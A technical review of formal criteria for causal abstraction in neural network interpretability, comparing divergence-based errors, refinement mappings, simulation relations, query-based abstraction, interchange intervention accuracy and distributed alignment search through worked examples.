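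Keeping the context fixed while changing the intervention means asking a counterfactual question, such as what Y would have been in this run if X had been 1. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, define agreement separately for observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions, and note that agreement at one level generally doesn't guarantee agreement at the next. In the fair-coin example, the two models agree on the observational and interventional distributions but not on the counterfactual one. The probability that Y would be 1 under both values of X is 0.5 in the low-level model and 0 in the high-level model.

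In medicine or economics, researchers can't repeat a case with everything else unchanged, so they may only be able to check that distributions are equal. With a network, they can easily rerun the same input. If N is part of that input, they can hold it fixed, force X to each value and see whether Y changes. The run-by-run comparison therefore seems the better standard for networks, since a researcher who reported only frequencies could conclude that a network uses X when it ignores X.

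### Measuring error with a divergence

Much of the later literature nevertheless compares distributions. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, use a framework due to Eigil Rischel in which one chooses a divergence *D*, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In the notation used here, the abstraction error is

$$\max_i\ D\big(\Pr\nolimits_H^{\,\omega(i)},\ \tau(\Pr\nolimits_L^{\,i})\big)$$

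The maximum covers every choice of high-level variables to force and every choice of variables to observe afterwards. An error of zero means the two routes of the commuting test give the same distributions. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) point out in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* that the framework accepts any surjective maps between variables and their values. Only the size of the error therefore distinguishes a good abstraction from an arbitrary one. If conditioning replaces intervening, the same formula measures observational agreement, and the false claim's error is zero.

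Rischel and Weichwald use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If one of two distributions is chosen with equal probability and a sample is drawn from it, the divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the sample gives about which distribution was chosen. Its square root is a metric with values between 0 and 1. This distance is about 0.38 for the false claim under interventions on X2, and 0 for the fair-coin pair.

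They object to choosing a metric on the high-level states, as Beckers and colleagues do, for two reasons. First, the researcher has to decide how important the high-level variables are while still finding out whether they are any good. Second, choosing a metric requires knowing what the model is for, and someone who knows that could simply test the model on the task. These objections are reasonable, but a divergence has a drawback too, because it doesn't measure how far apart two values are. If an experimenter sets both numbers in a sum and the high-level model predicts 14, a network that always outputs 15 gets the same maximum error as one that always outputs 114.

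They use the Jensen–Shannon distance mainly because, when someone simplifies a model in steps, the total error can never exceed the sum of the errors from each step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another, lacks this property. In their example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. Removing the influence of one produces a Kullback–Leibler error of 0.22, and then removing the influence of the other produces a further 0.39. The error of the final model relative to the original is 1.52, more than twice the sum, and they prove that such gaps have no upper limit. With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the two steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37.

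With a metric, the error bound depends on whether approximation comes before or after abstraction. If a high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network, replacing it with a model whose predictions are always within α of its own gives an error of at most α. If we instead replace the network with a simpler one whose activations stay within α of the original's, and then find an exact abstraction of the simpler network, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* gives a bound of *k*α, where *k* is the most by which τ stretches the distance between corresponding states of the two networks. A small difference in activations can change the value of a high-level variable, so *k* may be large, and an algorithm that perfectly fits a close copy of a network may fit the network itself poorly.

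### Lossy state maps

Some errors arise because the state map gives the same label to network states that behave differently. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, study what to do about such maps. The requirement that a map avoid this problem is the abstract invariance condition. For a map that reads each high-level variable from its own group of low-level variables, the condition is

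$$\tau(v_1) = \tau(v_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \tau_k(f_k(v_1,u)) = \tau_k(f_k(v_2,u))$$

for every context *u* and every group *k*, where $f_k$ stands for the equations that compute the group. In words, if two states have the same labels, whatever the low-level model computes from them must have the same labels too. Total cholesterol violates the condition.

In the main example, two equally likely insurance companies offer three plans. Claims succeed with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, and 0.1 under plan 2. The first company offers the plans with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the second with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. A data scientist who records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive can't determine the effect of a cheap plan, because the probability that a claim succeeds could be either 0.9 or 0.1. Any single prediction is off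 by at least 0.4 for one of the two cheap plans.

A projected abstraction keeps the two labels and moves the missing information into the outside inputs. The high-level model gains a hidden input that determines which cheap plan the customer has. "Choose a cheap plan" then means drawing one of the two cheap plans at the rate at which the company in question offers them. The first company offers plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, so the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. For the second company it is 0.26. (Over both companies the chance is 0.5. The paper prints 0.596, which results from weighting the companies 0.7 and 0.3, contrary to its own set-up.)

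Xia and Bareinboim prove that their construction always yields a high-level model that agrees with the low-level one on all observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions of the high-level variables, provided that high-level interventions have this randomized meaning. However, the high-level model may need causal links that the low-level model lacks. The company originally affected the outcome only through the plan, but in the projected model it also affects the outcome directly, because it changes which cheap plan the customer is likely to have. In an experiment with images of colored digits, where the label recorded only whether an image was light or dark, a model without the extra link never learned the right answer, while a model with the link became more accurate as the data grew.

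Beckers and colleagues would count the same ambiguity as error. Suppose their intervention distribution makes plans 1 and 2 equally likely. In 82% of contexts, a claim would succeed under one plan and fail under the other, so any prediction the high-level model makes in those contexts is wrong half the time. The average error is therefore at least 0.41, even for a model that matches the overall frequency perfectly by giving cheap plans a 50% success rate.

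For claims about networks, it seems better to report this error than to absorb it into a hidden input. In the hand-designed network that computes the larger of two numbers, a high-level variable that records only which number is larger violates the invariance condition, because the network also uses the size of the difference. Adding the size as a hidden input would restore agreement, but the hidden input would then account for behavior that the claim attributes to the variable. The rule for drawing low-level values can also be undefined for some interventions. On the inputs 1 and 2, the hidden units never indicate that the first number is larger, so there are no natural frequencies for drawing the values for that intervention. The researcher has to take them from another source, such as runs on other inputs.

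### Fixing the terms before the test

Without a stated tolerance, no one can refute the claim that a network approximately implements a high-level model. For finite models with compatible maps and lists of interventions, some tolerance is always large enough for the claim to pass. Stating a tolerance is not enough, though, because the same false claim can get very different scores.

| What the researcher measures | Score of the false claim about X2 |
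|---|---|
| Worst error, counting any difference between states as 1 | 1 |
| Average error when forcing X2 alone | 0.5 |
| Gap in the chance that Y = 1 when forcing X2 alone | 0.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance when forcing X2 alone | 0.38 |
| Average error when nearly always forcing X1 to the same value as X2 | about 0.1 |
| Average error with a weight of zero on Y | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.45, the claim would fail on the first two measures and pass on the other four. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore report a pass without falsifying any data. The threshold β makes this especially easy, because setting it just above the largest observed error makes the reported chance of a serious error zero.

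A refutable version of the claim would fix all of these in advance. It might state that when an experimenter forces only X2 to 0 or to 1, and X1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average error is at most 0.05, with any difference between states counted as 1. The tolerance should be well below the error of a model that guesses, which can be as low as 0.5 for a yes-or-no output. The experimenter runs each input under both interventions. Because the average error is at least 0.5 for one of the two values of X2, a few dozen inputs would be enough to reject the claim, even after allowing for sampling error with a confidence bound.

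A single run with an error above α refutes a claim about worst-case error, but for a large network no feasible number of successful runs can confirm one, because an untested intervention might still fail. Random sampling can support or refute a claim about average error, but only for the inputs and interventions that the researcher sampled from. A low average error therefore does not guarantee that the high-level model will predict the network's behaviour on very different inputs.

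## Relation-based criteria for probabilistic models

All the criteria discussed so far start from a state map, which takes a state of the network and returns a state of the high-level model. *Abstracting Probabilistic Models* (Belle, 2020) starts instead from statements in the high-level model. A refinement mapping translates each basic statement into a low-level one. A low-level state and a high-level state match if they agree on all of these statements, so the criterion rests on a relation between states. A relation can be more permissive than a function because it can match one state with several others. Belle's relation is in fact a function, but computer scientists who verify software and control systems use some relations that are not.

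### Translating statements instead of states

Belle describes each model by sentences and weights. The sentences are built from atoms, which are basic statements such as "course B is hard". The model's permitted states are the combinations of true and false atoms that the sentences don't rule out. Each atom and each negated atom has a weight, and the weight of a permitted state is the product of the weights of the atoms and negated atoms that are true in it. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the permitted states in which it is true, divided by the total weight of all permitted states.

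The main example is a university where a course is easy with probability 0.7, medium with probability 0.1 and hard with probability 0.2. A student with a low IQ who takes an easy course gets a grade of 7, 8, 9 or 10, each with probability 0.25. In any other course the possible grades are 5, 6, 7 and 8, again with probability 0.25 each. The high-level model distinguishes only easy courses from the rest, and only bad, OK and good grades. In an easy course the student's grade is OK or good with equal probability, and in other courses it is bad or OK with equal probability. The refinement mapping *m* connects the two models:

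| High-level atom | Low-level statement |
|---|---|
| The course is easy | The course is easy |
| The course is not easy | The course is medium or hard |
| The grade is bad | The grade is 5 or 6 |
| The grade is OK | The grade is 7 or 8 |
| The grade is good | The grade is 9 or 10 |

Compound statements translate piece by piece. The translation of "not φ" is "not *m*(φ)", and the translation of "φ and ψ" is "*m*(φ) and *m*(ψ)". A high-level state $M_H$ matches a low-level state $M_L$ if, for every high-level atom *p*,

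$$M_H \models p \iff M_L \models m(p)$$

where the symbol ⊨ means that the state on the left makes the statement on the right true. Belle proves that matching states then agree on every compound statement as well. The paper's word for matching states is "isomorphic", which may mislead, because several low-level states can match the same high-level state. An easy course with a grade of 7 and an easy course with a grade of 8 both match an easy course with an OK grade.

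### Sound, complete and exact abstraction

An abstraction is sound if every permitted low-level state matches some permitted high-level state. Anything that follows from the high-level sentences is then true of the low-level model too. Belle gives an example of an unsound abstraction, using a course catalogue in which computing courses include programming and physics courses include fieldwork. The abstraction replaces both subjects with "science", which translates to "computing or physics", and in the high-level model every science course includes both programming and fieldwork. The low-level sentences permit a computing course without fieldwork, but no permitted high-level state matches it.

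Completeness, conversely, requires every permitted high-level state to match some permitted low-level state. Suppose the high-level model of the university omits difficulty and allows any of the three grades in any course, while the low-level model adds that course B is hard. The high-level model then permits a student with a low IQ to get a good grade in B, which the low-level model rules out. The original university example is both sound and complete.

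Neither condition involves probabilities. The weighted versions add that an event with positive probability in one model can't have probability zero in the other. Weighted soundness requires that if the translation of an atom has positive probability in the low-level model, the atom has positive probability in the high-level model, and likewise for negated atoms. Weighted completeness requires the converse. Belle proves that if the condition holds for atoms and their negations, it holds for every statement. A high-level model that gave every student with a low IQ a good grade in easy courses would fail weighted soundness, since grades of 7 and 8 have positive probability for those students in the low-level model.

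Weighted exact abstraction requires soundness, completeness and equal probabilities for every high-level statement φ:

$$\Pr\nolimits_H(\varphi) = \Pr\nolimits_L(m(\varphi))$$

In the university example, a student with a low IQ who takes a course of unknown difficulty gets a bad grade with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, an OK grade with probability 0.5 and a good one with probability 0.35. Both models give these numbers. (They follow from the probabilities stated above. Belle's encoding of the example as weights is slightly off, because it allows a grade of 5 in an easy course.)

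### Why equal probabilities are not enough

Soundness and completeness are still needed when the probabilities are equal. Belle calls the criterion without them weak exact abstraction and shows that it accepts models whose sentences don't match. In the course catalogue, suppose that every computing or physics course without both programming and fieldwork has probability zero. (The paper misprints this condition, but the intention is clear.) The high-level rule about science courses then holds with probability 1 in both models, and the remaining weights can be chosen so that all probabilities agree. But the low-level sentences still allow a computing course without fieldwork, so the abstraction is weakly exact but unsound.

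In a more extreme example, the high-level model is a copy of the low-level model with two invented atoms, *p* and *q*, and a sentence requiring at least one of them to be true. The refinement mapping translates *p* into something that is always true and *q* into a contradiction. If *p* has probability 1 and *q* has probability 0, every probability matches. But the high-level model still permits states in which *q* is true, and no low-level state corresponds to them.

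This matters to Belle because people usually estimate probabilities from data, and new data can change them. If the university introduces a computing course without fieldwork, changing the weights is enough to update the low-level model but can't fix the high-level model, whose sentences rule out such a course. Similarly, in a network, a probability of zero may only mean that no test input produced a certain state. If the test inputs never contain a trigger phrase, a high-level model can be weakly exact on those inputs even though it rules out the states that the phrase would produce, which the network's equations permit.

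Checking every statement is a lot of work, so Belle proposes a shortcut for mappings in which different high-level atoms never share low-level atoms, much like the separate groups of variables in constructive abstraction. The shortcut relies on the claim that if each atom has the right probability, every compound statement does too. Belle's proof of this multiplies the probabilities of different atoms as though they were independent, and the claim is false without that assumption. Suppose that in a high-level model, students with a low IQ get bad, OK and good grades with probabilities 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35, whatever the course's difficulty. Each atom would have the right probability, but the probability of an easy course with a bad grade would be 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 instead of zero. This model would also pass Belle's shortcut for completeness. Comparing the probabilities of all complete high-level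 states is a reliable test, but the number of states can double with each new atom.

### A relation that is really a function

A low-level state settles whether each translated atom is true. It therefore settles the truth of every high-level atom, and so it can match only one high-level state. If we describe a high-level state by listing the atoms that are true in it, that state is

$$\tau_m(M_L) = \{\,p : M_L \models m(p)\,\}$$

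A state map is sound if it sends permitted low-level states only to permitted high-level states, and complete if it reaches every permitted high-level state. Exactness also requires the high-level distribution to be the one that results from translating low-level states, or $\Pr_H = \tau_m(\Pr_L)$. Belle acknowledges this in a footnote that describes the high-level distribution as essentially a "push-forward", the mathematical term for the distribution produced by applying a function to randomly drawn states.

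With finitely many states, one can also turn a state map into a refinement mapping. To translate an atom, one lists the low-level states that the map sends to states where the atom is true and joins their descriptions with "or". So Belle's criterion allows the same correspondences between states as a criterion based on a function. Its practical advantage is that a claimant has to write down what each high-level statement means in the low-level model, so a reader can dispute one translation at a time.

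The later paper *An Algebraic Framework for Hierarchical Probabilistic Abstraction* (Upreti and Belle, 2025) uses functions from the start. Its formal definition of "divergent" abstraction uses several high-level models, with a separate function to each, although its description of one low-level state corresponding to several high-level states sounds like a relation that isn't a function.

### How the false claim passes

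The push-forward condition is the commuting test restricted to the intervention that does nothing. Belle explains how to condition the high-level model on new low-level information, but the framework has no operation for intervening, such as making course B medium. Someone who learns that course B is medium finds the high-level atom whose translation mentions this, "the course is not easy", and conditions on that. The answers are the same as those from conditioning the low-level model on the course being medium or hard. This loses some detail but adds no assumption beyond what was observed.

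The false claim about X2 therefore passes even weighted exact abstraction. In Belle's terms, the example network has an atom N that is true when noise makes X2 differ from X1. Its sentences are that Y equals X1 and that X2 equals X1 unless N is true. X1 has probability 0.5 and N has probability 0.1. The false claim's model has the atoms Z, Y and N′, the sentence that Y equals Z unless N′ is true, and probabilities of 0.5 for Z and 0.1 for N′. The refinement mapping translates Z to X2, N′ to N and Y to itself.

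| X1 | N | X2 | Y | Matching state of the high-level model | Probability in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Z = 0, N′ = 0, Y = 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Z = 1, N′ = 0, Y = 1 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Z = 1, N′ = 1, Y = 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Z = 0, N′ = 1, Y = 1 | 0.05 |

These are all the permitted states of both models, and they match one to one. The abstraction is sound, complete and exact, and loses no information. The true claim, that X1 carries Z, also passes, so the criterion can't distinguish it from the false one.

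The problem is that a logical sentence has no direction. In a causal model, the equation Y = X1 means that the network computes Y from X1. The corresponding sentence only requires the two to be equal. Together with the sentence about noise, it implies that Y equals X2 unless N is true, which is what the false claim's model requires.

One could repair the criterion by writing a new pair of models for each intervention and requiring the same refinement mapping to work for every pair. To force X2 to 1, one replaces the sentence that connects X2 to X1 with the sentence "X2 is true". The network then permits a state in which X2 is 1, Y is 0 and there is no noise. No permitted state of the high-level model matches this, because Y equals Z in that model when there is no noise. The false claim would therefore fail at soundness, without any need to compare probabilities. But this repair amounts to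 a return to the commuting test with real interventions.

### Simulation relations in verification

The relations used to verify software and control systems can be many-to-many. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) traces them to Larsen and Skou, who defined probabilistic bisimulation in 1991. Bisimulation is a two-way equivalence between systems that change state step by step. Jonsson and Larsen extended the idea to arbitrary relations the same year, and other researchers developed it into a one-way version called probabilistic simulation.

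Suppose a relation *R* links low-level state *x* to high-level state *s*. The transition condition is that for every action in the high-level model there must be a low-level action after which the two systems are still related. Since both may move at random, this is a condition on distributions. There has to be a coupling, a joint distribution *W* over pairs of next states, with

$$\sum_{s'} W(x',s') = T_L(x'), \qquad \sum_{x'} W(x',s') = T_H(s'), \qquad W(R) = 1$$

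Here $T_L$ and $T_H$ are the distributions of the next low-level state *x′* and the next high-level state *s′*. The first two equations require *W* to agree with each system's probabilities, and the third requires it to put all its probability on related pairs.

*Characterising Probabilistic Alternating Simulation for Concurrent Games* (2019) gives an example with two states in one system, each with probability 1/2, and three in the other, each with probability 1/3. The relation links s1 to t1 and t2, and links s2 to t2 and t3. A coupling exists that gives (s1, t1) probability 1/3, (s1, t2) and (s2, t2) probability 1/6 each, and (s2, t3) probability 1/3. No function in either direction maps one distribution to the other, because thirds don't add up to a half and a function can't split a half into thirds.

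To show that no coupling exists, one looks for a set of states that is more probable than all the states related to it. *A Completeness Theorem for Probabilistic Regular Expressions* (2023) states the rule: a coupling on related pairs implies

$$\Pr\nolimits_1(B) \le \Pr\nolimits_2(R(B))$$

for every set *B* of states in the first system, where *R*(*B*) contains every state related to a member of *B*. For two full probability distributions the converse holds as well. If t3 had probability 0.7 in the example, for instance, t1 and t2 would share the remaining 0.3. State s1 has probability 0.5 and is related only to those two, so no coupling could exist.

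### A guarantee in one direction

In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) use a simulation relation to verify controllers for systems such as a pendulum, a unicycle and a planar robot. They divide the space of physical states into a grid and treat each cell as a high-level state. For each cell and action, the high-level model gives an interval for the probability of moving to every other cell. Each interval must contain the true probability from every point in the starting cell.

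To find the probability that a controller meets a requirement, such as reaching a target safely, they assume the worst case that the intervals allow. If the simulation relation holds, the result is a lower bound on the real probability:

$$\Pr\nolimits_H(\text{requirement}) \le \Pr\nolimits_L(\text{requirement})$$

Nazeri and colleagues estimate the intervals from data, so their guarantee also comes with a stated level of confidence.

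The guarantee is only a lower bound. A bound of 0.8 means that the real system succeeds at least 80% of the time, but it might succeed 99% of the time. With the same data and confidence level, the new method certified success probabilities up to 25 percentage points higher than an earlier method. Both bounds can be valid, so a high-level model can simulate a system correctly and still give a poor estimate of how often the system succeeds. *Flow Faster*, a study of algorithms for checking simulation, likewise notes that simulation preserves "safe" formulas, roughly those that limit the probability of a bad event.

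Here the relation is again a function. Nazeri and colleagues link each physical state to the cell that contains it, and assign each boundary point to just one cell. The one-sidedness comes from the intervals, which let the high-level model include behavior that the real system never shows.

Approximate versions also exist. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) uses one tolerance for the difference in outputs and another for the probability that the two systems stop being related. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) defines a two-way relation for neural networks and uses it to produce a smaller network with exactly the same outputs. Its approximate version no longer yields a unique reduced network, and the outputs may differ up to a bound that the method provides. This is useful for checking the safety of a large network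 through a smaller one, but it establishes only that their outputs agree.

### What simulation can detect in the example network

Unlike Belle's framework, simulation relations can include interventions, because one can treat an intervention as an action. Suppose the false claim pairs "force Z to 1" with "force X2 to 1" and related states must have the same value of Y. After the high-level action, Y equals 1 with probability 0.9, but the related states of the network have a total probability of only 0.5. This violates the inequality above, so no coupling exists and the claim fails.

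The claim would hold under a broader relation. If the relation compares only Z with X2 and ignores Y, every state after one action is related to every state after the other, so any coupling satisfies it. The claim would also hold with a vaguer high-level model. A model that allows any probability between 0 and 1 that Y equals 1 covers whatever the network does, but its guaranteed lower bound on that probability is zero. Verification researchers limit how broad the relation can be by labeling states with the properties that matter and requiring related states to have compatible labels. For a claim about a network, the labels should at least include the output.

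Even a narrow relation can miss a difference between two models, because it allows a different coupling for each action. The fair-coin pair, in which Y depends on X in only one of the two models, would therefore pass, although its average error is 0.5.

### Relating questions instead of states

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, by Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull, keeps the state map a function and puts the relation somewhere else, between the questions that one can ask of each model. They call these questions queries. An example is "what is the distribution of the outputs, given the inputs, if someone forces these variables?" Each model answers a query with a table of probabilities that takes inputs to outputs. An abstraction pairs every high-level query $Q_H$ with at least one low-level query $Q_L$, and requires that

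$$\tau \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau$$

This is the commuting test again, with τ translating inputs as well as results, but it now applies to any kind of query both models can answer.

The pairing can run in either direction. An upward abstraction maps low-level queries to high-level ones. It suits interventions with specific values, since many low-level interventions may implement the same high-level one. In the election model, for example, many patterns of 33 votes produce a total of 20 in a group. A downward abstraction maps each high-level query to a low-level one and suits queries that leave the values open. "Force the total of group 1" then corresponds to the single query "force votes 1 to 33", which takes the votes themselves as an extra input. Lorenz and Tull prove that filling in the values always turns such a downward abstraction into an upward one, as long as τ maps at least one low-level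 value to each high-level value.

Several definitions from the literature then differ mainly in the queries they compare:

| Queries | Direction of the pairing | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Specific interventions from a chosen list | Upward | Exact transformation |
| Forcing variables, with the values left open | Downward | Constructive abstraction |
| Giving variables the values they take on other inputs | Downward | Interchange abstraction |
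| Outcomes of several interventions on the same outside inputs | Downward | Counterfactual abstraction |
| Specific interventions after an invertible change of coordinates | Upward | Distributed abstraction |

The choice of queries determines what a test can refute. The false claim about X2 passes if the only query involves no intervention on the network, but it fails with the queries of constructive abstraction. The fair-coin pair fails with counterfactual queries, although it passes with queries about one intervention at a time. Schooltink and Zennaro similarly define a separate abstraction error for each of the observational, interventional and counterfactual levels.

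The framework also recovers a version of strong abstraction, but it seems too lenient for claims about networks. This version requires every high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart, and the intervention that does nothing to translate to itself. The claimant chooses the other low-level interventions, and each may replace a variable's equation with any other equation, including a random one. Someone could therefore translate "force X2 to 1 and make Y equal 1 with probability 0.9" as "force Z to 1". Both interventions give the same result, and similar translations work for the other interventions, so the false claim passes because the predicted effect was built into the intervention. Constructive abstraction rules this out by allowing the experimenter to force only the variables that are supposed to carry Z.

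Lorenz and Tull also introduce a stricter notion, component-level abstraction, which matches each mechanism of the high-level model to a fixed piece of the low-level model and requires the commuting equation to hold for each piece. The low-level computation behind every query must consist of these pieces. In Llama, one piece of the network would have to add the month number and the offset, and another would have to turn the sum into a month. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* contains a similar requirement, although Lorenz and Tull note that its definition needs a correction. Component-level abstraction comes closer than the other definitions to what people usually mean when they say that a network carries out the steps of an algorithm. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy it.

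### When to use a relation

A many-to-many relation between states is useful when the high-level model keeps information that the low-level system has discarded. Imagine a recurrent network, which overwrites its state at every step, that adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then forgets the two numbers. If the high-level model still records them, the network's state is compatible with 6 and 8 but also with 5 and 9. No function of that state can recover the right pair. A relation can link the state to every pair with a sum of 14, and the transition condition still holds because all of them lead to February. (One could also drop the two numbers from the high-level model once it has added them, which would make a function possible again.)

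A relation combined with a deliberately vague high-level model also works better when someone needs a guarantee rather than an explanation. For example, an engineer who wants to know that a robot will rarely crash can accept a high-level model that allows for crashes that never happen.

For claims that a network implements an algorithm, the same permissiveness is mostly a drawback. Suppose a relation lets each pattern of activations in Llama count as either of two neighboring sums. If an experimenter overwrites the pattern for 14 with the pattern for 15 and the output doesn't change, the claimant can reply that the new pattern also counts as 14. If a function assigned each pattern only one sum, the same result would count against the claim. A claimant who needs a relation should therefore choose it before the experiment and report how many high-level states each network state may match, since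 each extra match enlarges *R*(*B*) and makes the inequality harder to violate.

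## Interchange interventions, the criterion applied to real networks

Constructive abstraction requires the network and the high-level model to agree no matter what values an experimenter forces on the relevant activations. One layer of a language model has thousands of activations, so trying every combination is impossible, and most combinations would be meaningless because no input produces them. Researchers therefore use interchange interventions, in which they run the network on a second input and copy part of its state into the first run. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions after which the network's output equals the high-level model's prediction.

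### One swap, step by step

A blog post by Stanford AI Lab explains the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The claim is that the network first adds two of them, stores the sum in a group of hidden units, and then adds the third. The experimenter picks a base input, such as 1, 3 and 5, and a source input, such as 4, 5 and 6. She runs the network on the source and records the group's activations. She then runs it on the base, overwrites the group's activations with the recorded ones, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual.

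The same swap in the high-level model replaces the sum 1 + 3 with 4 + 5, so its output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. If the network also outputs 14, the swap succeeds. An output of 9, the correct answer for the base, would suggest that the group has no effect. An output of 15 would suggest that the group also carries the third number. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* argues that the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if the swaps succeed for every pair of inputs, both for this group and for the units that supposedly carry the third number.

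A standard test case is the hierarchical equality task, (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). The answer is true if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and an output that compares the two. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this model on inputs made of three shapes. Four of its hidden units respond to differences between the first two shapes, and four others to differences between the last two. One of their swaps takes the second variable from the source:

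| | Shapes | First pair equal | Second pair equal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | yes | no | false |
| Source | square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | no | yes | false |
| Base after the swap | as in the base | yes | yes | true |

In the network, the swap copies the values of the four units for the second pair from the source run, where they are all zero because the two triangles are identical. The units for the first pair are already zero, so the network outputs true. This is good evidence because the correct answer for both original inputs is false, so the copied units can't simply be carrying the source's answer.

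The units also encode how much two shapes differ, but the network's answer depends only on whether they differ. The hand-built network that computes a maximum failed a similar swap because it used the size of the difference. With three shapes there are only 81 possible inputs, so Geiger and colleagues checked every swap by computer, including all 531,441 ways of taking the two variables from separate sources, and the outputs always matched.

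### Interchange intervention accuracy

For one high-level variable Z and the group of activations G that supposedly carries it, the score is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,L_{G\leftarrow s}(b) = H_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

Here *D* is a set of pairs, each with a base *b* and a source *s*. $L_{G\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on *b* when G takes the value it has on *s*, and $H_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level model's output after the same swap. The bracket is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If every source equals its base, the swaps change nothing and IIA is just the rate at which the two models give the same output.

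In the example network with Y = X1, the false claim that X2 carries Z has an IIA of 0.5 when base and source are random and independent. Swapping X2 never changes the network's output, but the high-level model's prediction depends on the source's X2, which is equally likely to take either value. For the true claim, swapping X1 makes Y equal to the source's X1, as the high-level model predicts, so the IIA is 1.

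In terms of approximate abstraction, 1 − IIA is an average error that counts any wrong output as 1. It leaves out three parts of the formal criterion. First, researchers can test only a sample of the interventions, because the number of input pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. Even 1,000 sentences give a million ordered pairs.

Second, IIA usually compares only outputs, not whole states as the commuting test does. In the hierarchical equality task, a swap that wrongly reversed both equality variables would not lower IIA, because the answer depends only on whether the two variables have the same value.

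The third omission is activations that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues assign each pattern of activations the value that the high-level variable has on the input that produced it. If two inputs produce the same pattern but require different values, the claim fails. Patterns that no input produces get no value, so the network's behavior on them can't count against the claim. This restriction is sensible if the question is how the network processes its inputs. It also separates explaining a network from controlling it. Overwriting a vector that is the same for every input may steer the network, but swapping that vector between inputs never has any effect. Even so, a swap that replaces only part of a layer can create a combination of activations that no input produces, which is one source of false matches.

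### Why a score needs a baseline

The false claim scores 0.5 because the swaps succeed in half of the pairs and fail in the other half. They succeed when X2 has the same value in the base and the source, because the high-level model then predicts no change and the network's output doesn't change. They fail whenever the high-level model predicts a change. If X2 had the same value in 90% of the test pairs, the same false claim would score 0.9.

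An IIA means little unless we know what a useless intervention would score on the same pairs. One remedy is to count only the swaps that should change the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to look for a carry variable in four-digit arithmetic. Each pair of problems differs in the carry into one column, and a successful swap has to change exactly one digit of the answer, so a swap with no effect would score zero. On problems not used in the search, the best interventions scored 1.6% for one version of the language model and 12.5% for another. These scores give almost no support for a carry variable, at least in the places and coordinates the search covered.

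Another remedy is to repeat the test with randomly chosen coordinates, as Wu and colleagues did for Alpaca after reviewers questioned whether IIA was well calibrated. At the place in the network where they examined this most closely, using random coordinates lowered the score for the algorithm with two boundary checks from 0.83 to 0.53.

### The 2021 study of natural language inference

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* applied interchange interventions to a difficult language task. The network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences come from templates with quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs, such as "every silly professor sells not every book". The high-level model is a tree that computes how each word in the first sentence relates to its counterpart in the second, then how the phrases relate,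 and finally how the sentences relate.

The study compared BERT, an early language model, with a BiLSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. BERT answered 88.5% of the test questions correctly and the BiLSTM 46.3%. To find out whether BERT succeeded by following the tree, the researchers took 1,000 questions it had answered correctly and ran interchange interventions on all one million ordered pairs. They repeated this for each of the tree's intermediate variables at many places in the network.

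For each variable, "Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks" looked for the largest set of questions within which every swap succeeded in both directions, rather than reporting an average. The high-level model fits exactly on such a set. The set also had to contain at least one swap that should change the answer. Otherwise, questions that share a value of the variable would qualify even if the swapped activations did nothing. For almost every variable, the sets were sizeable in BERT and much smaller in the BiLSTM. Probes could decode the relation between the sentences' object phrases from nearly every place examined, but swaps revealed an effect on the answer in only a few places.

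The researchers tested each variable in a separate high-level model with no other intermediate variables, so the results don't show that BERT computes the whole tree in order. They had also trained BERT on the correct relations between matching phrases, so some of the structure they found may reflect that training. Without this extra training, BERT's accuracy was only 54.5%.

### Distributed alignment search

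The 2021 study could test only places chosen in advance, and it assumed that each variable had its own set of neurons, but a neuron may contribute to several variables at once. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of a layer and swaps coordinates in the rotated space.

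Their small example is a network that computes "*p* and *q*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, adds these, subtracts 1.8, and answers true if the result is positive. It is always right. To test the claim that the first hidden unit carries *p*, we can use a base input with *p* false and *q* true, and a source input with both true. When we replace the base's first hidden value with the source's, the high-level model predicts true, but the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and answers false. If we first undo the rotation, the two coordinates are exactly *p* and *q*. Swapping the first coordinate then gives the same activations as two true inputs, so the result is 0.08 and the network answers true.

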